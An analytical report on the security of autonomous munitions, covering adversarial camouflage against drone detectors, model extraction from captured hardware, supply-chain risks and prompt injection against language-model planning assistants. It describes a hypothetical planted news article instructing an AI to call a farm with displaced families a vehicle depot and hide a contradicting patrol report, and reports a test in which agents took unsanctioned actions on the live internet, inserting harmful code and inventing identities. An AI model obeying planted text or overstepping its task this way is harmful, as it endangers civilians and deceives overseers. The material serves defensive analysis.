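*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports a similar result in digital tests. The detector's mean average precision was 56 out of 100 without a pattern, 20 with a random pattern on the vehicle's roof and 6 with an optimised one. The paper's outdoor results are the 2021 figures from Du and colleagues, so the two papers contain results from only one field trial.

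The attack worked less well in the newest trial with printed patterns. Shrestha and colleagues compared every optimised pattern with a control of the same size. In simulation, the optimised patterns beat the controls by at most 2.6 percentage points on any of the four detectors. Some models that label each pixel, rather than drawing boxes, were more vulnerable. The researchers then photographed printed roof decals from about 21 to 48 metres away and detected no effect. They calculated that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 percent. Their simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, so the outdoor test could not rule out that prediction.

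Small models make it practical to test camouflage from more angles. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports tests with patterns printed on 1:24 models of an Audi. A camera two metres from the model has roughly the view it would have 48 metres from a real car, but the test leaves out most of the haze, dust and engine vibration that would affect a drone's view of its target. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports strong results outside simulation for patterns that people wear, including when viewpoint, pose and lighting change.

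### What ten frames of video can hide

A munition has many chances to find a vehicle because its camera takes many pictures. If the pattern gives each frame an independent 50 percent chance of missing a truck, the chance that all ten frames in a pass miss it is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

But the same pattern appears in every frame, and light, angle and distance barely change between consecutive frames. Suppose the detector misses 95 percent of frames on the half of passes where conditions suit the pattern, and 5 percent on the rest. It still misses half of all frames on average, but it now misses the truck in all ten frames on about 300 passes in 1,000 (0.5 × 0.95¹⁰) instead of one.

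Weapon software may also require several detections before it accepts a target, to avoid attacking because of one mistaken frame. Software that requires three detections in ten frames would accept the truck on about 945 of 1,000 passes if the misses are independent, but on only about 506 if they occur together. The share of missed frames is 50 percent in both cases, so a test should count the passes on which the munition fails.

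### RAND's case for scepticism

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, argue that patterns meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply (*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

Researchers drove a Jeep through desert and woodland while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They tested patterns designed to hide the Jeep from three detectors, and assumed that the attacker knew everything about each detector. In digital tests, the patterns reduced detection to nearly zero. Outdoors, they interfered with detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres) because the camera could no longer distinguish their details. The results are also limited because two detectors were not designed for desert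 scenes, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a pattern.

The researchers infer that hiding a target from a distant surveillance aircraft would take a pattern at least the size of a football field, which no vehicle can carry. The enemy also can't choose the aircraft's angle. They calculate that even if a pattern worked in 99 percent of frames, a detector running at 30 frames a second would find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, assuming uncorrelated errors.

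RAND objects to the cost of adversarial attacks because simpler methods often work better. Its researchers tested software that identified speakers correctly in 82 percent of recordings. A computed adversarial signal lowered this to 70 percent, but ordinary static lowered it to 56 percent and reducing the recording's sampling rate to 32 percent. Smith and Ingram also warn that attacks developed in academic research may fail in real conditions, and say that a cyber attack on the AI is often more practical if the attacker has access.

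RAND argues that once an army discovers a pattern that fools its model, it can retrain the model, so the enemy may get to use each pattern only once.

### Where the sceptical case is weaker

The objection about distance is strong for surveillance aircraft, but distance matters mainly because it determines how many pixels cover the pattern. In the setting that Shrestha and colleagues used, each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal two metres wide spans about 36 pixels. If the same camera were ten times farther away, the decal would span fewer than four pixels and the pattern would disappear. A seven-metre truck would span only 12 or 13 pixels, so the detector would also have little detail from which to recognise it. A zoom lens would restore the detail in both the truck and the pattern.

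Ukraine's trials required drones to detect a vehicle from at least 500 metres. A pattern that works only within 30 metres would probably take effect too late against such a drone, which at 30 metres a second would already be on course and one second from impact. A roof sheet like those tested is therefore less of a threat to the example munition than a pattern covering a whole vehicle.

Du and colleagues may have had more success than RAND partly because they knew the scene in advance. They optimised their patterns on images of the same street and car park where they later tested them, taken from about the same heights. RAND's Jeep moved through varied terrain while the drone changed altitude. An army defending a depot knows its own ground and can prepare for it, but it has much less control over the scene when its vehicles are moving.

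RAND's calculation of one detection every 3.3 seconds assumes that the pattern succeeds or fails independently in each video frame. If a 99 percent success rate instead means that the pattern works throughout 99 of 100 passes, the detector never finds the vehicle on those 99. Real cases will lie between these two extremes, and a test would have to follow the same vehicle through many separate passes to find out where.

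Attackers may also need less knowledge than RAND's conclusion suggests. RAND researchers attacked a classifier they had trained on small everyday images. Before the attacks, it classified 73 percent of images correctly. Attackers with full knowledge reduced this to 8 percent, and attackers who had neither the model nor its training data reduced it to 18 percent. The attackers could change every pixel digitally, so these results don't predict how well paint would disguise a truck, but they show that keeping the weights secret may protect a model only slightly.

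Attackers who don't have the model can design a pattern against a similar one, and the pattern may transfer, meaning that it also fools the original model. The Fraunhofer team designed its patterns against one version of YOLO and tried them on four generations of the family. Average precision fell by about 0.37 overall, though the most resistant model lost only 0.18. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that patterns placed around a target transfer well between aerial detectors. Shrestha and colleagues, however, found only small effects on detectors, which suggests that transfer can be weak. Transfer seems most likely between closely related models, so an enemy has a good starting point when a munition's detector is built from a popular public base model.

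An attacker who can run a detector but can't read its weights can still design camouflage to fool it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes how researchers trained a second network to predict the scores a detector would give to a camouflaged vehicle, then searched for the pattern with the lowest predicted score. The method needs many trials with the detector, which an attacker could run on a captured munition.

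The enemy can combine a pattern with the simpler methods by printing it on a camouflage net that he needs anyway. After the first design, each copy costs little. Retraining helps only after somebody notices the problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that noticing it is hard when the pattern hides a vehicle, since a missed vehicle triggers no alarm.

RAND's study also leaves out patterns that create false targets. RAND assumed that people would review positive detections, so it expected false alarms mainly to waste the reviewers' time. But when a munition can attack after losing its link, a false alarm can kill people. RAND's reassuring conclusion therefore doesn't cover the most dangerous error the example fleet could make.

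The trials so far suggest that developers should test the munition against nets, smoke and decoys before they spend much on testing it against optimised patterns. These older methods need no access to the model and have long been used in war. But a developer who does no tests with patterns at all would be relying on a handful of outdoor trials with roof-sized sheets.

### Adversarial training and certified robustness

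In **adversarial training**, engineers attack a detector during its development. They compute patterns that hide vehicles from the detector, add images containing these patterns to the training set with correct labels, and retrain. They then repeat the process, because new patterns may work on the retrained model.

Retraining a detector can work very well against a known trick. RAND trained a detector on radar images, where it scored a mean average precision of 57, then simulated metal reflectors, which appear as bright spots on radar, in the middle of the vehicles. The score fell to 32 but recovered to 56 after retraining on such images. But a reflector looks much the same every time, whereas an enemy can keep computing new patterns. Each round of retraining also takes computing time and often reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images.

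**Certified robustness** is a mathematical proof that a model will resist a defined set of attacks. A common form guarantees that the model's output will stay the same for every alteration d to the input that satisfies ‖d‖ ≤ ε, where ‖d‖ measures the size of the alteration and ε is a chosen limit. The proof covers even attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet, which testing against a list of attacks cannot do.

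Painting a truck can easily exceed the limit, because paint makes large changes to many pixels. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* cites earlier work on this gap between academic limits and what attackers can do. Some certificates instead cover any change inside a patch of a stated size, but they don't help if the enemy covers the whole vehicle. Certification can also be slow. A method that ran the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of each frame would need 30,000 runs a second for video at 30 frames a second, far too many for a small drone. Certification is therefore more practical for a single important image at a headquarters than for the munition's final approach.

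Engineers can also change the system around the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues for managing the risk through the design of systems and processes. For the munition, this could mean a smaller search area, or a rule against attacking without the link when the detector's scores change sharply from frame to frame. These measures limit the damage from patterns that still fool the detector, but they also make the weapon less useful when the enemy jams its link.

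A force can also keep spare models to replace a detector after the enemy learns how to deceive it. RAND's researchers found that this can backfire if the spares have to share one dataset. Their image classifier kept 18 percent accuracy when an attacker without inside knowledge targeted it. When they divided the training data among three models, each kept only 10 to 12 percent. A force that wants spares would therefore need more training data as well.

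In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, call strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many adversarial attacks. Cyber defence does little against patterns painted to fool a sensor, because the attacker doesn't need to break into the system.

### What DARPA's GARD programme produced

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, created the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme to find broader defences. DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected models only against specific, predefined attacks. Its main example was an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's model read as a 45 mph speed limit. DARPA's *GARD* page adds that attacks were becoming more effective against defences while requiring less knowledge of the target.

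GARD's best-documented results are tools for testing. One is Armory, a testbed in which researchers can run a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and check whether the result holds. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing software library that GARD has developed further. According to DARPA (2021), the library covers data poisoning and model theft as well as altered inputs. Before putting a defence into a weapon, developers can use these tools to find out whether it fails. But a good result in Armory applies only to the attacks and scenarios tested, so it does not guarantee that the defence will work against others.

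When GARD's tools became public, its programme manager, Bruce Draper, called techniques for defending trained models "brand new" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*). In 2024, DARPA passed defensive technology from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*). The transfer makes the work available to military developers but doesn't show how well it protects a particular weapon. DARPA's later SABER programme concentrates on red teaming.

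### Combining sensors

A printed pattern that deceives a camera is unlikely to deceive radar, so RAND recommends combining several kinds of sensor. A cheaper alternative is to use one camera and run the detector on several sizes of each frame, since a pattern that works at one size may fail at another. Thermal cameras also help, but the Fraunhofer paper cites experiments in which people evaded them by wearing insulating material with a computed pattern.

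Extra sensors help only if the software combines their results sensibly. RAND examined the 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. An enemy who can make a detector's labels change from frame to frame could cause the same failure in a weapon with the same design.

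Developers also have to decide what happens when the sensors disagree. Suppose the munition has a camera and a thermal sensor, each of which detects 90 percent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 5 percent of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. If their errors are independent, the two possible rules give very different results:

| Rule for attacking | Armoured vehicles accepted | Civilian vehicles accepted | What the enemy must do to hide |
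|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 99% | 9.75% | Deceive both sensors |
| Both sensors must agree | 81% | 0.25% | Deceive one sensor |

Requiring both sensors to agree is the better rule for a weapon that can attack without a person, because missing a vehicle wastes a munition while a mistaken attack can kill civilians. But under this rule a second sensor makes hiding easier, because the enemy can choose which of the two to deceive. The second sensor also adds weight, power use and cost to each of the 1,000 munitions. A surveillance system that only alerts an analyst could accept a detection from either sensor, if the analyst has time to check the additional false alarms.

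## Captured weapons, stolen models and untrusted hardware

In a long war, the enemy will probably recover at least one working munition. If each launch in the example fleet gives the enemy a 1 percent chance of recovering the munition in good condition, the enemy has a 63 percent chance of recovering at least one in 100 launches and a 95 percent chance in 300.

### What an intact munition contains

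The munition's storage holds the detector's weights, the software that turns detections into steering commands, images for navigation, the list of permitted targets, and the keys, which are secret numbers the munition uses to decrypt data or check that a command is genuine.

Keys are the most urgent loss, because the enemy may be able to use them to listen to or command other munitions. Mission data show where the force planned to search, though they may be out of date within days. The enemy can learn from the target list which objects to disguise and which to imitate, and from the software how many detections the munition needs before it attacks. With the weights, he can calculate a deceptive pattern directly and test it on the captured munition before he risks a real vehicle. He could also fine-tune the detector for his own drones, which would save much of the work of collecting and labelling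 images.

### What investigators recovered in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage of this drone and others that struck the city. Some had failed to detonate and were largely intact. They contained cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers for running AI models, but no antennas for contacting an operator.

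Ukrainian officials say the module in the fatal drone had no encryption. Specialists could therefore view the terrain images the drone used for navigation and read code showing which kinds of target it could recognise. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that modules from intact test drones were also unencrypted. Neither account mentions the detector's weights, but copying them from an unencrypted module would probably be no harder than copying the code.

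The investigators inferred that the drone chose its final target by itself. They based this on the missing antennas, the lack of radio signals from the group of about six drones, and the code. The code is the most important evidence, because a drone without an antenna could also fly to stored coordinates and explode there. Outsiders have to rely on the investigators' description of the code.

Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. They could have learned from the recovered code that the tanks needed disguising, though they might have inferred it from the attacks alone. It is unclear how well the sheeting works.

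Other captures also combine firm findings with guesses. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that the Shahed drone Ukraine shot down in Sumy Oblast in June 2025 carried an infrared camera as well as a Jetson Orin. The camera is a firm finding, and it is useful to defenders because paint alone may not hide a warm vehicle from it. Ukrainian intelligence also found only one satellite navigation module in the Russian V2U drone. It concluded that Russia had "likely" given up satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine's Sumy Oblast*. That conclusion is a guess, since a designer might also fit a single module to save money.

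### Three ways to copy a model

**Reading the storage** is the easiest way to steal a model if the files are unencrypted. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can unpack a phone app with ordinary software tools and extract the model inside. An enemy who can read the storage on a Jetson module could take its model in much the same way.

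**Observing the chip** can reveal a model even when its stored files are encrypted. A working processor gives off electromagnetic radiation that varies slightly with the numbers it handles. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 common network designs on a Jetson Nano, an older relative of the Orin, and found that they were easy to distinguish by their radiation.

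In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) went further and recovered individual weights. A network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results in steps. Someone who knows the inputs can predict how the radiation should vary for each possible value of a weight, then measure it over many runs and keep the value whose prediction fits best.

The measurements took ten days on a Jetson Nano and one day on a Jetson Orin Nano, and each weight then needed five or six minutes of computing. The researchers recovered 9,564 of the model's millions of parameters from the Jetson Nano and 316 from the Orin Nano. At six minutes each, 5 million weights would take one computer 57 years, or 1,000 computers three weeks. The Orin Nano is harder to attack because each sum beyond the network's first layer depends on four weights at once, which raises the number of possibilities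 from 256 to more than four billion.

Horvath and colleagues judge that copying a whole model was beyond their own computing resources but within those of a state. They did not copy one, so this is an estimate. The attacker also needs to know the network's design and have an identical device to practise on, but neither is much of an obstacle when the enemy can buy the same module for a few hundred dollars.

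**Querying the device** means giving it inputs and recording its outputs. The enemy can then train a substitute model on these pairs. A company that offers a model over the internet can limit the number of queries from each customer, but nobody can impose that limit on a captured munition. At 30 frames a second, the munition would process about 2.6 million images in a day. The enemy learns less from each image if only the munition's steering movements are visible, not the detector's scores.

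### How long the protections last

The protections against capture depend on one another, and most of them only delay an enemy who can keep the munition for years.

**Verified start-up** makes the munition check its own software. A small program fixed in the chip checks the signature on the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after it, until the chain reaches the weights. If someone replaces the weights in a depot, the munition won't start. But the check doesn't keep the files secret, so an enemy who only wants the detector can copy the storage and run the files on his own computer, without the check.

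**Encrypting the weights** would prevent that. Anyone who removes the memory chip gets unreadable data unless they also have the key. Encryption doesn't fully protect the weights while the munition is running, because the processor has to decrypt them to use them. An enemy can then observe the chip or query the detector.

**Hardware key storage** puts the key in a protected part of the chip that only verified software can use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for developers of the most advanced models, calls for such storage together with signed code and tamper protection. It also warns that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. The draft is for data centres, which have walls and guards that a munition in the field lacks. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and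 colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 studies, finds that isolating a model inside a device makes attacks harder, but that researchers have repeatedly bypassed the isolation.

A munition that can start without outside input will also start, and decrypt its weights, when an enemy turns it on. Operators could instead load the decryption key just before launch, into memory that is erased when power is lost. A munition that landed and ran out of battery would then contain encrypted weights but no key, as would every munition in a captured depot. However, the crew would have one more task to do under pressure, and the enemy would have a reason to steal the key-loading equipment. The method also fails if the enemy reaches the munition while it still has power.

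**Anti-tamper measures** make a captured munition harder to open or learn from. They include hard resin around the chips, fine wires that break when someone drills through the case, and shielding to contain the chips' radiation. Horvath and colleagues also suggest randomly changing the order of the calculations, or mixing random numbers into them, so that the radiation reveals less about the weights. Mixing in random numbers slows the detector down, which matters when it has to process live video. Nvidia acknowledged the researchers' findings and advised customers to prevent physical access, but a force can't do that once a munition is behind enemy lines. An enemy who captures several munitions can also ruin most of them while learning how to open one.

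**Erasure on loss** removes the secrets before the enemy can read them. The munition only has to erase the key, which takes a fraction of a second, because the encrypted weights are useless without it. Choosing the trigger is harder. If losing the datalink triggers erasure, the enemy can disable the whole fleet in flight by jamming the link. If only a hard impact triggers it, a munition that lands softly will still hold the key. A timer covers both cases but gives the enemy some time to extract the key before it is erased. The force cannot rely on the warhead to destroy the computer, as the intact drones in Zaporizhzhia showed. Erasure also fails if the enemy cuts the power before it starts, unless the key is stored in memory that is lost when the power goes.

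Delay is more useful for secrets that soon go out of date. Three weeks of protection is plenty for a search area that changes every day, but much less useful for a detector that will stay in service for a year.

### One shared key or 1,000 separate keys

An authenticated datalink lets the munition reject forged commands. The operator's equipment uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message, and the munition repeats the calculation and compares the results. Each message also includes a number that is never reused, so the munition can reject a genuine command that the enemy has recorded and sent again. Authentication does not stop jamming, and an enemy who has the key can forge commands.

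If the enemy captures one munition from the example fleet and extracts everything in it, the damage depends on whether the developer gave all 1,000 munitions the same datalink key.

| What the enemy tries | One shared key | A separate key for each munition |
|---|---|---|
| Sending forged commands | Works on all 1,000 | Works only on the captured one |
| Reading messages on the datalink | Works for all 1,000 | Works only for the captured one |
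| Copying the detector | Gets the model that all 1,000 use | Gets the model that all 1,000 use |
| Rehearsing deception | Results apply to all 1,000 | Results apply to all 1,000 |

Separate keys are well worth the extra work they create. Each ground station needs the keys of every munition it controls, so capturing the station exposes them all. The force also has to cancel the key of each lost munition. It often won't know whether a missing munition exploded or landed intact, so it should assume the munition was captured.

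Updates need a different arrangement, because the same file goes to the whole fleet. Headquarters signs the file with a private key that never leaves the building. The munitions carry only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so an enemy who extracts it can't forge an update. The system fails if the enemy steals the private key or gets someone at headquarters to sign a bad file. An enemy might also send out an old, genuinely signed update with a known flaw, so each munition should reject any version older than its own.

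None of this protects the common detector, and encrypting it 1,000 different ways doesn't help, since the enemy needs to decrypt only one copy. Using image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues digitally altered pictures to fool one device's model, then tried the same pictures on other devices. Adversarial training, which gives some protection when the attacker doesn't have the model, stopped none of these attacks. Retraining the model with different settings for each device stopped between 30 and 44 percent, depending on the strength of the attack.

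The researchers' own method changes the structure and weights of each copy in a way meant to preserve its accuracy. It stopped between 35 and 57 percent of attacks in the same comparison, and the altered copies' results differed from the original's by about 3 percent on average. In another test, an attacker with one altered copy fooled the others in 46 percent of attempts, while an attacker with the original model succeeded in 80 percent. The developer would therefore have to guard the original closely.

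Varied copies would partly protect the example fleet, but the percentages may not apply to painted vehicles and moving drones. Varying the copies would also complicate testing, because a laboratory would have to consider 1,000 slightly different detectors instead of one. Five or ten versions would be more practical. Judging by the retraining results, many of the enemy's patterns may still work if a force replaces a captured detector with one trained on the same images.

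A force should therefore protect keys before model weights, because it can limit the damage from a stolen key to one munition but should expect to lose the weights eventually. In RAND's digital tests, keeping the model secret gave only slight protection anyway.

### Counterfeit and foreign parts

An enemy who can't capture a munition may be able to influence what goes into it. A counterfeit chip is usually an old or inferior part with a false label. It may fail in heat or under vibration, which makes the munition unreliable, but its seller normally wants money rather than access. A part altered for sabotage or spying will probably work normally until the attacker needs it, so ordinary quality tests are unlikely to reveal the alteration.

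Thiergart and colleagues recommend physical inspection, tests for counterfeits and signs of tampering, and using more than one supplier where possible. These checks can show that a part does not match its label. They are much less effective against a hidden function that the manufacturer itself added, because the part is then genuine.

The risk from an untrusted drone part depends on what the part does. A bad motor can ground the drone, but it handles no data. The radio module handles every command, and a camera with its own software can alter the images that reach the detector. A force with limited time should examine the radio, the camera and the main computer first.

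Foreign parts also make a force dependent on other countries. The V2U is assembled mostly from Chinese parts, with a Japanese image sensor, a relay from an Irish company and the American Jetson, according to UNITED24 Media. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin to four families of Russian weapons. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that one of these, a cruise missile, had a module dating from March 2025, after the West had imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia. Ukraine publishes such findings to help its partners block the supply, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026). A captured weapon can therefore reveal its maker's suppliers as well as its own secrets. But Russia has so far kept obtaining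 the modules, which many resellers sell second-hand.

### India's cancelled drone contracts

In February 2025, Indian media reported that the defence establishment had cancelled three contracts for 400 army logistics drones because the drones contained Chinese components. According to Punekar News' *India Cancels Rs 230 Crore Drone Contracts Over Chinese Components* (2025), the army had ordered 200 medium-altitude, 100 heavyweight and 100 lightweight drones from a company in Chennai. The contracts, made in 2023 under emergency procurement rules, were worth more than 230 crore rupees, or about $26 million.

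The report relies on unnamed sources. Pardafas' *India Cancels Contracts for 400 Drones Over Chinese Security Concerns* quotes a named person who confirmed the cancellations, but he works for a think tank affiliated with the governing party, not for the ministry.

India had already restricted Chinese parts. Military officials had told bidders for drone contracts that they would not accept equipment or components from countries that share a land border with India, according to minutes described by the South China Morning Post. One tender document referred to "security loopholes" and required vendors to disclose where their components came from. Profit's *India bars makers of military drones from using Chinese parts* reports that security leaders were worried about communications, cameras, radio transmission and operating software, which handle a drone's data.

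In June 2024, the defence ministry wrote to some manufacturers to warn them against Chinese components. It also suspended an order for 200 drones from one of them while it investigated. The Quint's *One Year On, Should India Revisit its Drone Components Ban?* reports that the manufacturers denied acting in bad faith and described their drones as made in India. The article also says that China produces more than 70 percent of the materials crucial to India's drone assembly lines. A drone designed and assembled in India can therefore still break the rule.

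Firstpost's *After hacking incidents at border, India scraps deal for 400 drones* (2025) links the cancellation to reports that drones with Chinese parts had been hacked along the border. Such incidents are a good reason to investigate, but they don't prove the parts were at fault. An enemy can also take over a drone made entirely of Indian parts if its datalink accepts forged commands.

After the cancellation, manufacturers had to provide comprehensive certificates, and the forces planned more counter-checks and technical validation, according to Defense Mirror's *Indian Army Scraps Drone Contracts with Domestic Firms over Chinese Components*. The ministry also asked three industry associations to warn their members against Chinese parts. Planned screening would check for malicious code as well as Chinese-made parts and electronics, according to Punekar News.

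The technical checks are the more valuable part of this policy. If a certificate turns out to be false, the ministry has grounds to cancel the contract, but the vendor may not know where its supplier's supplier bought a chip. Enforcing a ban based on origin is easier than searching parts for hidden functions, but parts from permitted countries still need checks.

### Why source code does not replace inspection

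India's draft acquisition procedure for 2026 would require vendors to prove full control of the design and source code, according to *The Big Reset In How India Builds Its Defence Is Here* (Jha, 2026). Source code is the form of a program that people write and read, before software converts it into the form a computer runs.

Access to the hardware design and source code would help inspectors considerably. With the design, they can list the parts that should be on each board and check a delivered munition against the list. With the source code, they can look for hard-coded passwords or commands that the documents don't mention. They can also compile the code themselves and compare the result with the software on the munition. If the developer has made compilation repeatable, any difference needs an explanation.

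A vendor that controls the whole design may still buy the radio module from someone else, containing software it has never seen. The factory may fit a different chip from the one in the drawings because the original was out of stock. The source code also reveals very little about the detector, whose behaviour depends on its weights. An inspector could read every line and miss a backdoor in the weights, so he also needs to know where the data and weights came from.

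Inspectors therefore have to open some of the delivered munitions. Suppose they take apart 50 of the 1,000, chosen at random, and can recognise a wrong part. If 100 munitions contain one, the inspectors have a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only ten do, the chance falls to about 40 percent. Random inspection is a good defence against a supplier who substitutes cheap parts throughout a batch, but a much weaker one against an enemy who has altered a few munitions. To detect those, the force needs checks it can run on every unit, such as comparing the installed software with the approved version.

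## Language models and AI agents in command and targeting software

An enemy who can influence the software that recommends where to send the fleet can misdirect it without capturing a munition. Some of that software now contains a general-purpose language model, also called a foundation model, which its developer trained on large amounts of text for many uses rather than one military task.

### How a language model becomes part of a military tool

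A language model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the wrapper, acts on that text. Suppose the brigade that operates the example fleet gives its planning officers an assistant, and an officer asks it where to search for armoured vehicles tonight. The wrapper combines the developer's standing instructions, the officer's question and a list of tools, one of which searches patrol reports, into one long input for the model. If the model writes a search request in the agreed format, the wrapper runs the search, adds the results to the input and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes an answer, such as a proposal to send three munitions to a particular wood.

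Developers call a model an agent when it works through many steps with little direction. Its permissions are the tools and data that the software around it lets it use. The same model can summarise news in one product and redirect drones in another, so a model's name reveals little about how dangerous a product is.

### Which forces use them

The best public evidence comes from the United States, much of it from a lawsuit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. By January 2026, the terms of use allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. According to an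 appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024. That phrase could cover anything from drafting a summary to ranking targets.

Contractors offer more ambitious tools. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes systems that automatically assign tasks to drones and propose kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. Anduril has an AI partnership with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. Primer Technologies has advertised a platform that writes targeting reports from public sources, as Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) note in *Mind the Gap*. The US Army is also adding AI to its new command platform, NGC2.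 However, advertisements and partnerships are weak evidence of what troops use.

There is less public information about these systems outside the United States. Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which helped to select targets in Gaza, often come up in this debate, but Khlaaf et al. point out that neither is a foundation model.

### One planted document

Prompt injection means placing text in the material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. An enemy who knows that the example brigade collects local news could publish an article about a flooded road and include instructions addressed to AI systems. These could tell them to describe a certain farm as a confirmed vehicle depot and to leave out any report that contradicts this.

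That night, the assistant's search returns twelve documents. Eleven are genuine, including a patrol report that displaced families are living at the farm. The wrapper adds all twelve to the model's input. If the injection works, the model recommends the farm as a search area and omits the patrol report. The officer sees a fluent summary with a normal-looking list of sources.

A false article without a hidden instruction could also mislead the brigade, and armies have always had to deal with planted stories. But the summary would still include the patrol report, which contradicts the article. With prompt injection, an instruction in one document changes how the model handles the other eleven, including the patrol report.

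The harm depends on what the wrapper permits:

| The assistant may | What the planted text could cause | What could still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise documents | A false recommendation | An officer who opens the original reports |
| Search secret files as well | Secret details in a summary meant for a wider audience | A check on who receives the summary |
| Send messages and edit the shared map | Leaked secrets, and a false target on every unit's screen | Units that check the target's source |
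| Assign tasks to drones | Drones in the wrong place, or over enemy air defences | A drone operator who questions the task |
| Release a munition | An attack on the farm | Perhaps only the munition's own detector |

The last permission makes the assistant part of a weapon rather than a decision-support system. The munition's detector is also poor protection, because it might mistake a tractor at the farm for an armoured vehicle.

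Permissions can be more dangerous in combination than separately. If an assistant reads public articles, holds secrets and can send messages, an enemy could plant instructions in an article to make it send the secrets out. An assistant that holds no secrets has none to leak, and one that reads only trusted files is hard for an outsider to manipulate.

### Why the flaw is hard to remove

Databases have a related weakness. Attackers found they could type a command into a web form and have the database run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

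A language model has no such separation. The developer's instructions, the officer's question and the enemy's article reach it as one sequence of tokens. The wrapper can put markers around the article, and the developer can train the model to ignore any instructions between them. But the model learns this from examples, just as the munition's detector learns to recognise trucks, and an attacker can look for wording that the examples didn't cover.

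The developer also cannot simply train the model to ignore every instruction in a document, because military documents contain many legitimate instructions. If a message from division headquarters cancels a patrol, the assistant has to plan without that patrol, even though the message arrived through the same search as the news article.

Tests of defences give very different results depending on how hard the attacker tries. In *AgentDojo* (2024), Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues gave agents 97 office tasks, such as handling email and bank payments, and planted prompt injections in the material the agents read. The attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25 percent of cases. Adding a separate injection detector reduced this to 8 percent.

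*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules), adapting the attacks to each defence. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

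Neither study involved a military tool, and newer models may do better. The adaptive test is still closer to the brigade's problem, because an enemy with months to prepare will try more than one wording. He would find it harder than the researchers did, since he can't see the brigade's wrapper or its results, but he can fail often and still succeed. If each planted article had an independent 8 percent chance of working, 30 articles would give him a 92 percent chance of at least one success. He would need to vary the articles, because copies of the same trick would not be independent.

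### Agents that exceed their task

An agent can also do damage without enemy involvement. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, an agent tried to insert harmful code into open-source software and invented online identities to help get it accepted.

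Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so the count overstates their variety. The agents also didn't have to break out of a closed test, because AISI deliberately gave them internet access, according to its technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters meant to stop misuse for hacking. Willison considers the outcome entirely unsurprising under those conditions. He is right that the set-up made it easy, but nobody had asked the agents to deceive strangers in order to solve the challenge they were given.

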